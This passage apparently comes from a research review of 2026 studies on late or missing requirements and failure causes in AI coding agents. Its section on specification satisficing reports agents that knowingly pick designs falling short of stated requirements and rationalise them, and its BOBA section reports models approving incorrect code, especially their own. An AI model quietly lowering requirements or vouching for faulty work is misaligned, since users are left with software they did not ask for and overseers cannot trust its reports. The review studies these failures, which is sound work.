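| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. At this elasticity, if 1% more code initially yields 0.5% more output at the next stage, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only about 26% without extra human effort.

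This supports the idea that human work now holds back software production, but it doesn't show that requirements work in particular does. The data begin with writing lines of code, so the study doesn't measure the time people spend deciding what to build. Demirer and colleagues name reviewing pull requests and launching products as the bottlenecks. A review might be slow because the reviewer is asking whether anyone wants the change, or just because they are looking for coding mistakes. Releases can also lag simply because a team that publishes once a month may put more changes into each release.

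Other figures have the same ambiguity. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) argues for controlling AI development through specifications, and cites data from over 10,000 developers showing 98% more pull requests, 91% longer reviews and no improvement in delivery. Those numbers are more direct evidence of a problem in review than in requirements. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* places the bottleneck in specification, review and verification together. That may well be right, but a manager still wouldn't know which to fix first. To separate them, somebody would have to record the hours people spend settling requirements and the rework that results from wrong ones.

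Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but their total use in the first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Perhaps developers are building things that nobody wants, though the apps might also be poor, or people may need time to find them. Even an app that nobody wants may be what its developer intended, in which case there is no requirements error.

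## Does a coding agent lose more when it learns a requirement late?

Researchers can test something close to the delayed issue effect on AI agents by withholding some of a task's requirements, supplying them partway through a run, and comparing how often the agent succeeds when it learns them early, late or never. Agents usually succeed more often when they learn them early. How much a late requirement lowers the success rate depends on the task and the kind of information, and one large benchmark shows a result in the opposite direction.

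### Supplying the missing information partway through

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran the experiment closest to Boehm's curve. They used 84 tasks from three benchmarks, and each task was missing information. MCP-Atlas has short tasks in which agents use software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro has agents fix real problems in code repositories. The missing information could be a goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background context. In the online shop, "include the delivery charge" would be a constraint, and the name of the table that holds the orders would be an input.

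Some agents had the full instructions from the start, some never got the missing part, and the rest got it in a message 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the run. The message was worded like a user's afterthought: "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measures the value of the information, not the agents' skill at asking for it. Four models, one of them tested only on MCP-Atlas, tried each task three times under each condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

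The scores are pass@3, the probability that at least one of three tries succeeds. This measure is generous, since an agent that succeeds on a third of its tries would score about 0.70 if the tries were independent.

| Benchmark and missing information | Known from the start | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
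| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent a missing goal had almost its full value 10% of the way through the run and none by 70%. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet but hadn't named the format, and all three models chose the wrong one. Agents that were told the right format halfway through often had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% the information came after the agents had finished.

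Delay did much less harm on SWE-Bench Pro, the only one of the three benchmarks devoted to repairing code. A goal supplied at the 90% point still raised the score from 0.46 to 0.71, more than half the gain it produced at 10%. Late constraints kept about half their value and late inputs about a third.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model of commitment. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, then

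value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

because the agent can't take those actions back. For code this assumption is too strong, since an agent can usually rewrite a function it wrote ten minutes earlier. That may be one reason why late information still helped on SWE-Bench Pro.

The detailed results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none at all. Of the 22 scores across the three benchmarks for information that arrived at 70% or 90%, six are below the score for never supplying it, four are equal and twelve are above, including all eight on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the six fall short by only 0.01. The strongest evidence of real harm is for a late input on MCP-Atlas (0.25 against 0.33), but that gap amounts to two or three of about 30 task-model pairs.

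The samples are small throughout the table. The SWE-Bench Pro row for goals rests on 21 pairings, and its score falls to 0.67 at the midpoint and then rises to 0.81, so chance alone can produce swings as large as the trend. The timing is also rough, because the researchers set it by the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions, which for some SWE-Bench Pro tasks was one. In those tasks all five messages arrived after the first action, so "late" meant the same as "early", which would make the decline look flatter than it is. Models may also attend more to a separate message than to the same words in a long prompt, which could explain why agents that learned an input at 10% did better than agents that had it from the start.

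The study also counts wasted actions, meaning actions before the message that don't occur in a fully informed run. On SWE-Bench Pro these rose from 0.7 when the message came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. Some increase is inevitable, because more actions come before a later message. But on TheAgentCompany the share of wasted actions also rose, from zero to 21.7%. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, since an agent that looks through a database for the right table may learn something useful.

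In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, agents could ask a simulated user for the missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The prompt warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool, so agents without that warning could well ask less often. The agents that asked did so about halfway through on average, which would be too late for a missing goal on MCP-Atlas. It is unclear whether that was too late for these tasks, because on TheAgentCompany even a goal supplied 10% of the way through made no difference.

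### Asking the client before coding or during it

The models in that experiment are about a year old, and they were always given the right answer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that had to get the requirements from a client. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions the client, played by another AI model that knows the full requirements. The agent then builds the software alone and passes only if the result meets every acceptance test.

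GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67 of 100 tasks. The researchers also varied what the agent could find out, and when, for two of the other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed out of 100 | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6 | 5 |
| Questions at any time during coding | 26 | 13 |
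| Questions only before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Missing requirements clearly cause most of these projects to fail. Compared with no contact, asking questions first gains Luna 43 tasks (95% confidence interval 33 to 53) and Flash 34 (25 to 43). Providing the complete requirements adds another 26 and 32 tasks, respectively, and those intervals also exclude zero. Agents missed some of this further gain because they stopped asking questions too soon. Across the nine models, the client had fully disclosed only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements when the questions ended.

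A task passes only if the agent meets every requirement, so an agent that gets the shop's refund page right except for gift cards scores the same as one that builds nothing. This makes the differences look larger than they would if each requirement were scored separately. Luna met 38% of individual requirements with no contact, 83% after asking and 93% with the full list. A task has about five requirements, and if each has an 83% chance of success, independently of the others, all five succeed only 39% of the time.

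Luna passed 23 more tasks when questions came before coding than when they came during coding, and Flash passed 26 more. For Luna, 30 tasks passed only when the questions came before coding and seven only when they came during it. For Flash, the counts were 29 and three.

This comparison doesn't isolate timing, so it supports settling requirements early less strongly than it appears to. Li and colleagues also quizzed the agents on what the client wanted. Luna scored 71.8% after asking first and 59.0% when it could ask while coding, and Flash scored 73.2% and 50.9%. Both agents therefore learned less about the requirements when they mixed questions with coding, so more requirements were missing altogether, not just late. Perhaps they asked fewer or worse questions once they had code to work on, which would mean that agents need a separate phase for questions.

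Luna and Flash are also among the weaker models in the study. They cost about ten cents a task, compared with more than five dollars for GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might cope better with new information while it codes, so a gap of 23 or 26 tasks may not apply to the best agents.

The simulated client could bias the results either way. It has access to every requirement, never changes one and replies at once, and another model checks its replies for mistakes. The shop's owner would not be this reliable. But the simulated client is instructed not to volunteer requirements, whereas a helpful owner might mention gift cards without being asked. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after the initial request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. A workflow that ends all contact before coding would miss any later ones that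 the client couldn't have stated earlier.

### Old assumptions that stay in the conversation

Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that agents confuse outdated assumptions with current requirements when answers, old guesses and code revisions accumulate. Evidence from other experiments makes this plausible.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved an agent's work partway through a coding task and continued it twice, once undisturbed and once after a relevant change. GPT-6 Astra finished 67% of its undisturbed runs but only 25% of those with a change. The researchers introduced each change at nine points, from early to late, and scored each system by how often both continuations succeeded (or the agent had finished before the change). The four strongest systems scored lower with late changes than with early ones: GPT-6 Astra by 20 percentage points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 15, GPT-5.6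 Sol by 13 and Claude Opus 5 by 12. Several open models scored up to three points higher with late changes, but their overall scores were below 10%, so they had little room to fall.

These figures cover 17 current systems, so they are a useful check on the older models. But the timing figures pool all 12 kinds of change in *SWE-Shift*, and only three of those concern requirements: a hidden constraint comes to light, feedback corrects a mistake, or the user revises the goal. The others include edits by colleagues, expired login sessions and out-of-date test results. The scoring is also strict. In one case the agent's code passed the original tests, but the run failed because the agent hadn't rechecked the current evidence before editing and had changed more than it was allowed to.

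Huang and colleagues then tried to help five of the systems. They announced the change, let the agent look up the current state of the project, and finally deleted the conversation from before the change. In four of the five systems, deleting the old conversation added more than either of the other steps. All three together added six to nine points. A larger computing budget helped much less and made almost no difference beyond four million tokens. This suggests that learning of a change late hurts agents partly because they keep reading their own outdated reasoning, though success rates stayed below 18% even with all the help.

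Late corrections can also hurt a model that is still thinking and hasn't touched any code. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections to maths and programming problems at different points in a model's reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. The researchers attributed about 80% of the errors after such updates to what they call self-doubt, in which the model fails to check the new information and take it in. A short extra instruction removed the loss on the easier maths problems and reduced it on harder maths and on programming. They tested mostly small open models giving a single answer, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much a large agent working in a repository would lose.

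*SpecPath* (2026) removes lateness as a factor and varies only how the requirements reached their final form. One agent reads the final version directly, and another reads a series of revisions that add up to the same requirements. Average accuracy hardly changed, but in 35 of 100 sets of runs where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the equivalent histories. Some of these failures may be luck, because an agent that sometimes fails anyway had several histories to fail on. If the rest were caused by the revisions, a specification with "refund the goods" on page 2 and a correction on page 9 is riskier than one that gives only the final rule.

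After a correction, someone using an agent can easily write out the current requirements in full and start a new session, instead of adding one more message to a long conversation. The new session starts without the earlier conversation, whereas a human programmer who had spent a month on the wrong rule would still remember it.

### When requirements that arrive later do no harm

Having all the requirements at the start is not an advantage in every experiment. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks, presenting each task in three ways. The agent got every requirement at the start in the first version and received them over two to eight stages in the second. The third version added reports of failures to the staged requirements, and the agent had up to two chances per stage to fix them. The final requirements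 and tests were the same in all three.

| How the requirements arrived | Tasks completed | Tokens per run (millions) | Tokens per completed task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| In stages | 51.6% | 12.1 | 23.4 |
| In stages, with failure reports | 64.1% | 17.8 | 27.8 |

All 12 models completed more tasks when the requirements came in stages. If lateness always hurt, the opposite should have happened.

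However, the agents in the staged runs got a new turn for each request, while the agents given all the requirements at the start got only one session. The test system also skipped any request the software already met, so the agent learned from each message that something specific was still missing. A fairer comparison would give the agent with the full list the same number of turns, and the advantage of stages might then shrink or disappear.

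More importantly for the delayed issue effect, the later requirements in this benchmark only add to the earlier ones and never correct them. Suppose the shop's owner asks for refunds to bank cards and, once those work, for refunds to gift cards. The second request arrives late but doesn't require the agent to change its earlier work. If the owner instead explains that "refund the price of the goods" should have included delivery, the agent must find and change what it built. Feng and colleagues tested late additions, while the supporters of Boehm's curve were talking about late corrections. The result supports building in small steps, as Boehm and Basili recommended for small systems, and doesn't contradict the experiments in which agents began with false or incomplete information.

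Even requirements that only added to earlier ones caused problems when they arrived in stages. In the runs with failure reports, the researchers rechecked requirements that an agent had already met, and 11.4% had stopped working. The staged runs without reports used 38% more tokens per completed task than the runs that gave the agent every requirement at the start. For GPT-6 Astra, staging raised the completion rate from 59% to 69% but took about 4.5 times as many tokens per completed task.

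### Why a success rate isn't a repair cost

A cost multiplier compares a finished early repair with a finished late one. The study of 171 projects, for example, used repair times for defects that developers had removed. Most of the agent experiments instead set a fixed amount of effort, or let the agent decide when to stop, and then count the successful runs. A score of 0.39 doesn't show how much more work the failed runs needed.

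A success rate gives a rough cost if we assume that someone repeats each failed run until it works. Luna would then need about two attempts per task on average when it asks first (49% success) and just under four when it asks during coding (26%). Asking during coding therefore costs about 1.9 times as much as asking first, and for Flash the ratio is exactly three. But this assumes that failures are random. If an agent misunderstands the same requirement every time, more attempts won't help, and a person has to find out what went wrong. The calculation also leaves out the person who checks each attempt, who probably costs far more than ten cents. And it can't be applied to pass@3, which already combines three attempts.

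Wasted actions look more like a cost. On SWE-Bench Pro they rise from 0.7 to 10.4, almost fifteenfold, which is well within the range that McConnell gives for early defects. But that is an increase of only about ten steps, each a tool call or a message. The count also stops when the message arrives, so it leaves out the later work of repairing the code, which Boehm's curve was meant to show.

Restarting limits how much work a late correction can add within a single run. Suppose the shop's owner corrects the refund rule when the agent is 90% done, and the agent discards its work and starts again. The job then takes 1.9 runs' worth of work, compared with 1.1 if the correction had come at 10%. The later correction wastes nine times as much work, but the whole job takes only 1.7 times as much. Both ratios are correct, but the first makes the delay sound worse. If a run takes an hour, the difference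 is 48 minutes of computer time, provided that the agent hasn't yet sent any refunds.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that navigate websites, uses measures closer to a repair cost. It interrupts the agent with a changed request, counts the further actions the agent needs to succeed, and compares the agent's actions and output tokens with those of an uninterrupted run on the same task. A study of coding agents could do the same for a corrected requirement and add the time people spend noticing the error, deciding what they want and checking the repair. That human time made up most of the cost of a late requirements error in the earlier worked example, but none of these experiments measures it. The experiments also end when the agent delivers its work, at most a few hours after the missing requirement could first have mattered, while the errors behind the hundredfold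 figures had often spent years in software that customers were using.

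## Do agents fail because of the requirements or because of their own code?

If agents make coding errors cheap to fix, requirements errors may account for most of the remaining cost, but only if they cause a fair share of the failures. Researchers have tried to measure that share by reading failed runs and identifying what went wrong in each. Their estimates range from 6% of failures in one benchmark to two-thirds of one agent's failures in another. Much of the gap comes from differences in who wrote the requirements and what the researchers counted as misunderstanding them.

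### When people wrote the requirements

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, studied whether agents fail at understanding requirements, planning or coding. They took 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 open-source projects, kept the original wording, and ran each one twice with 18 combinations of model and harness (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its commands). The agents solved 31.5% on average. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the failed runs and assigned each to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Requirements failures were the largest group for most combinations, at 24.5 to 46.0% of runs. Coding accounted for 7.4 to 37.4% and planning for 5.5 to 17.8%.

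To judge what an agent should have understood, the researchers had a model list what each report left out by comparing it with the code, the discussion and the change that developers eventually made. Two of the researchers checked the list. The average report left out 4.5 points that mattered. One report described how the program OpenRefine removed spaces from the ends of values when it imported tab-separated files, even with trimming switched off. It didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files, which the same part of the program handles, should stay as it was.

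An agent that changes both kinds of import has broken a rule that nobody gave it, so in one sense the writer made a requirements error. But most programmers would take a complaint about tab-separated files to apply only to those files. About 60% of the unstated points concerned technical details such as interfaces, naming conventions and data structure, which a careful agent can often learn from the repository. The agents recovered the purpose and scope of a change most reliably and did much worse on some of the technical points. Codex, for instance, covered only 42% of those about code structure.

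Report writers can't fully explain the requirements failures, because the same model failed differently under two harnesses that received the same reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of the tasks under both Claude Code and Codex. Under Claude Code, 40.5% of its runs failed on requirements and 7.4% on coding, so requirements made up two-thirds of all its failures. Under Codex, 26.4% failed on requirements and 23.9% on coding.

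The counting rule is also biased towards blaming requirements, because they come first. If an agent misses the requirement about comma-separated files and then also writes a faulty loop, the run counts only as a requirements failure. HSE's analysis of industrial incidents had the same weakness, because it allowed only one primary cause per incident.

Someone who delegates work may find it more useful to ask whether the agent could have discovered the missing requirement. Suppose the shop's specification doesn't mention gift cards, but the existing code records how much of each order a customer paid by gift card. An agent that never looks at that code has been careless. But if the owner wants gift-card refunds to expire after a year and has told nobody, the agent can't find that out by reading. The agents in *SWE-RPG* couldn't ask questions, so both cases would count as requirements failures.

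Several of the same researchers got almost the opposite result from another benchmark. In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 proposals for changes to large systems such as Python and Kubernetes. Members of those projects wrote the proposals, which average about 5,000 words, compared with 300 for the reports in *SWE-RPG*. The best agents completed 14 of the 100. The researchers divided the blame for each failure among seven phases of work. They attributed only 6% of it to understanding the requirements, compared with about 33% to finding the right places in the code and 27% to editing the code. Agents typically changed some of the modules that the developers had changed but missed others.

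The longer text probably explains part of the difference, because it leaves less unsaid. How each paper labels failures also matters. If an agent doesn't realise that a change affects a second module, *Lolbench* classifies this as failing to find the right code, while *SWE-RPG* could classify it as missing a requirement about technical context.

Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both taken from the developers' own solution. Success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the best went from 14% to 34%. This information describes how to build the feature, so the agents' need for it doesn't mean that the proposals were wrong. An exception would be a name that the tests use but the proposal never mentions, like `get_annotation` in OpenAI's audit. Even with this help, the agents failed at least 66% of the tasks, which suggests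 that their own work was a large part of the problem.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs in which agents worked by typing commands. A model drafted the labels and people made the final decision on each. The most common cause was a false premise (30.7%), where the agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked. Lack of knowledge came next (24.0%), then neglect of a requirement stated in the task (14.9%). The agents used models from 2025, so current agents may make these mistakes in different proportions.

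One of these false premises was about the computer, not the task. An agent found that `sudo`, a command that grants administrator rights, wasn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the required folder, and created it somewhere else. Better requirements wouldn't have prevented this. However, none of the nine labels covers a faulty task description. If ambiguous wording had led an agent to guess wrongly, the annotators would presumably have recorded a false premise or "other" (0.6% of the runs).

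### When independent agents fail in the same place

If many agents build from one specification and fail on the same inputs, it is tempting to blame the specification. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested how often this happens by repeating a well-known experiment from 1986. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. (N-version programming means running several such programs and letting them vote.)

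Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed a first screening. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 115.

Most of the failing programs went wrong on clauses 9 and 14, which require programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The clauses are clear, but many agents made the same geometry mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with one very wide angle, a smaller circle can contain them, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. The paper's analysis of the faults therefore doesn't support the claim in its introduction that most of the errors came from weaknesses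 in the specification.

Clauses 3 and 10 are ambiguous because they require the program to compare angles without specifying whether to measure the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The two are mathematically equivalent, but the program must treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so in very close cases the choice changes the answer. Far fewer programs failed on these clauses.

This complicates the two-builder test for ambiguity from *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*. Two agents may disagree because the requirements are ambiguous or because one of them made a coding mistake. They may also agree because both made the same mistake, such as using the wrong circle. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, because it removes mistakes that only one program makes.

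### Agents that settle for less

Agents sometimes fail to meet a requirement they have read. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a way to meet a requirement, then choose another that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. The paper calls this specification satisficing. In one task, a function had to repair the fields of a record that had failed to convert, while preserving the rest. The agent first planned to change only the failed fields, then chose a design that could overwrite good ones, which it described as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

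The reasons fall into four types. The agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some cases won't arise, decide that a weaker version is good enough, or think that the requirement conflicts with another. An agent building the shop's refund page might leave out gift cards because it decides that few customers use them.

To find such choices, the researchers interrupted each agent just before it began to code and, posing as the task's maintainers, asked where it had decided to handle a requirement differently from the text. GPT-5.6 Luna reported satisficing in 61 of 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided, and nobody checked whether the choices ended up in the final code.

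The counts also don't show that satisficing causes most failures. Without the interruption, Luna solved 47.1% of the 61 tasks in which it had reported satisficing and 40.9% of the other 52. If satisficing were the main problem, Luna should have done worse on the 61 tasks. Satisficing does seem to cause some failures, because asking Luna to reconsider its choices raised its success rate from 47.1% to 55.7% on those tasks, but only from 40.9% to 42.3% on the rest.

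Most of these choices look like the agent's fault, but a few may be the fault of whoever wrote the requirements. An agent that reports a conflict between two requirements could be right. In the record-repair task, the agent complained that the specification was ambiguous about overwriting good fields. This was a poor excuse because the specification used the word "preserving", but it would have been a useful warning if the specification had been vaguer.

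### When models wrote the requirements

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tried to remove faulty requirements so they could attribute the remaining failures to the agents. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. Language models wrote each specification from the tests that the developers had added, and models from three families checked it against those tests until all three accepted the same text. The agent worked through each chain by building on its own earlier code. It started a new conversation for each request and received no feedback on whether it had succeeded.

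Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, although they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. That drop doesn't by itself show that mistakes spread, because an agent that fails one request in 20 at random would get through 20 in a row only 36% of the time. Better evidence comes from giving a model the same request both on top of its own undetected mistake and on top of the developers' code.

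| Model | Next request fails on the developers' code | Next request fails on code with an undetected mistake | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

These figures count only the tests for the new request, so the old mistake doesn't add to them directly. For Astra and Kimi, the mistake clearly made the next request harder. Construx's description of defects contaminating later work therefore fits code as well as requirements. Agents also rarely fixed the damage, and only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

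Agents did almost as well building on their own code, once it had passed its checks, as on the developers' code, with an average gap of one percentage point. Telling an agent only that verification had failed and letting it try one repair raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on code that had been correct from the start.

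The agents were poor at supplying that check themselves. Cuadron and Gupta showed each model equal numbers of correct and incorrect implementations, and the models judged 53% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95% of the incorrect implementations. The three GPT models caught more of the incorrect ones but also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones, and they were much more lenient towards code they had written. Running tests didn't help much. Submissions that passed the agent's own tests failed the hidden ones 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

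These results are strong evidence against putting all the effort into the specification, though some of the failures did come from the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every failed request from the models' first attempts.

| Label | Share of 4,787 failures |
|---|---|
| Broke behaviour that had worked before | 27.8% |
| Left out part of the specification | 14.1% |
| Wrong logic | 10.6% |
| New code that the tested part of the program never reaches | 6.9% |
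| Other mistakes by the agent | 4.4% |
| Suspected fault in the test or specification | 33.3% |
| No label | 2.9% |

Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, then reran the 1,733 failures that were unlabeled or had a suspected fault in the test or specification. It confirmed 795 cases in which a hidden test required more than the specification did or contradicted it. About 17% of all failures therefore seem to come from missing, wrong or overly narrow requirements, even though three models had approved every specification.

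That percentage is rough. In an earlier check, two models gave the same label to only 55% of failures. Some other attempt or model had passed nearly all of the requests that Fable 5.1 re-examined, so either agents could often guess what the specification left out, or some of the 795 confirmations are mistaken.

The largest group in the table is also harder to classify than it looks. When an agent broke working behaviour, it had usually built that behaviour itself for an earlier request in the same chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's history for anything it had to keep compatible. It saw that a feature was only one commit old, decided that nobody could depend on it yet, and redesigned it. It had built that feature itself, in a conversation it no longer had. This counts as a coding mistake, but for the agent the requirement was missing, because it had never seen the tests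 that protected the feature and no longer had the specification that described it. Teams might avoid some of these failures by keeping old specifications where the next agent will read them.

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents build 50 Python projects from requirements documents that a model had drafted and people had corrected. The agents of that time met about half of the requirements. The researchers concluded that the agents failed mainly because they omitted requirements and checked their own work poorly, not because they wrote incorrect code. The omitted requirements were in the documents, so the omissions were implementation defects, even if the agents' planning was to blame, and they don't support the case for improving the specification.

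### When researchers deleted the details

Some researchers control the quality of the requirements by starting with a good specification and removing parts of it. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) is the most relevant example for people who write subgoals. It used 51 tasks that each required writing a class, a group of functions that share the same data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating and a program joined the halves.

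| What the specification contained | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that don't say how to store the data | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the names of the functions and their inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing detail from the specification lowered the score of an agent working alone by 33 points and that of a pair dividing the work by 34. The gap between them stayed at around 30 points, so a better specification helped both about equally but didn't make up for dividing the work. Part of the gap existed because only the lone agent could see the code that sets up the shared data. When the pair could see it too, they still scored 17.6 points lower than the lone agent with full descriptions.

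The main reason was that the two agents stored data differently. In the online shop, one agent might keep refunds as a list while the other expects to look them up by order number. Each agent's code could work alone but fail when combined. A planner who splits the refund feature between agents therefore has to specify the shared data format, which a single agent wouldn't need.

The size of the gap is less reliable, because Chacón Sartori told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries (lookup tables). These instructions conflict, so the experiment contains a requirements error that a sensible planner would avoid. Chacón Sartori argues that agents with different prompts or training pick up such habits anyway. That is plausible, but the main comparisons don't include two agents without the opposing instructions. The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, are also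 from 2025.

The study also tested a late repair. A third agent tried to combine the incompatible halves, which the pair had written from names and inputs alone. With the same bare specification, it passed 52.7% of tests. With the full specification, it passed 88.9%, the same rate as one agent working alone from the start. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves did not improve the results. For a small class, then, supplying the full requirements at the end made up the whole loss, perhaps because the third agent could simply rewrite the class. In a larger project, it would make sense to give whoever combines the parts the whole specification, not just the subgoals.

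Experiments like this can measure how much damage a missing detail does, but not how often writers leave one out. The same is true of *SWE-Clar*, which deliberately hid details that its tests still checked for. The requirements were therefore bound to cause most of the failures when agents couldn't ask for the missing details.

### How the choice of benchmark can fix the answer

The other studies' results also depend largely on their design. The table shows where a faulty requirement would end up in each one.

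| Study | Who wrote the requirements | Where a faulty requirement would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | People reporting real problems | As the agent's failure to understand the requirements |
| Peng and colleagues | Members of open-source projects | Often as failure to find or edit the right code |
| Zhao and colleagues | People who prepared the tasks | Probably as a false premise |
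| Ron and colleagues | People, for an experiment in the 1980s | As programs that disagree or fail together |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Models, with other models as auditors | As a fault in the test or specification |
| Zeng and colleagues | A model, with corrections by people | As a requirement that the agent didn't meet |
| Chacón Sartori | A researcher who deleted details | As a lower score than with the full text |

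Only Cuadron and Gupta labeled requirements faults separately, and they had worked hardest to remove such faults beforehand. Their 17% remained after the audit. A team that writes its specifications quickly and without review would probably see a higher share.

Benchmark makers have good reason to remove flawed tasks, since a test that contradicts its own description is useless for comparing models. Wang and Zhang used a version of SWE-bench Pro in which the makers had corrected such contradictions. Luna solved 91% of its tasks without help, leaving few failures to explain. But correcting a flawed description also removes a requirements error from the benchmark, and real clients' requests aren't corrected in this way. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the original reports and listed what was missing from them, which made their benchmark much more likely to reveal requirements failures.

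A company can get a more relevant answer from its own failed runs by recording whether the code in each one broke a written requirement, missed something that the repository or earlier documents made clear, or missed something only the client knew. *SWE-RPG* and *Lolbench* disagree about the second group, which better access to documents might reduce without longer specifications. The third group shows how much the company could gain by asking its clients more questions.

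### Do people or models write better subgoals?

None of these eight studies had people and models write requirements, plans or subgoals for the same tasks, so they can't show whether human planners make more requirements errors than AI planners, or different kinds. This gap is serious because Agarwal and colleagues' interviews suggest that agents already draft most specifications in spec-driven development.

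The human-written reports in *SWE-RPG* left out an average of 4.5 important points. In BOBA, at least one of the three auditing models initially rejected about a quarter of the model-written specifications. These figures don't show whether people or models write better requirements, because the first counts omissions, using the developers' finished change as a guide, and the second counts documents that a model found inadequate.

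The models in BOBA could also see the tests that would decide whether the work was correct, which no planner can, and they wrote the specification to match. The model that drafted Zeng and colleagues' documents had the finished source code. In both cases, the models were describing software that already existed, which is much easier than working out from a conversation what the shop's owner wants.

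In a fair comparison, a person and a model would have the same access to a client, each would divide the job into subgoals, and the same agents would work from both sets. The acceptance tests would have to be based on what the client wants, and neither planner should see them. Researchers could then count how many failures came from a bad subgoal and how many from bad code written for a good one. They should also record how long the person took, since making half as many planning errors might not justify several hours of human work if an agent can redo the task in ten minutes.

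## Can agents notice that a requirement is missing?

A poor specification would do much less damage if agents reliably noticed gaps in their instructions, but so far they notice only some. In *SWE-Clar*, agents could question a client, but they had fully obtained only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements when they stopped asking.

Suppose the shop's specification doesn't mention orders paid partly by gift card. For a question to help, the agent must notice the gap, judge that it matters and that the existing code doesn't settle it, ask in a way that gets the answer, and then write code that follows it.

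### How each step can fail

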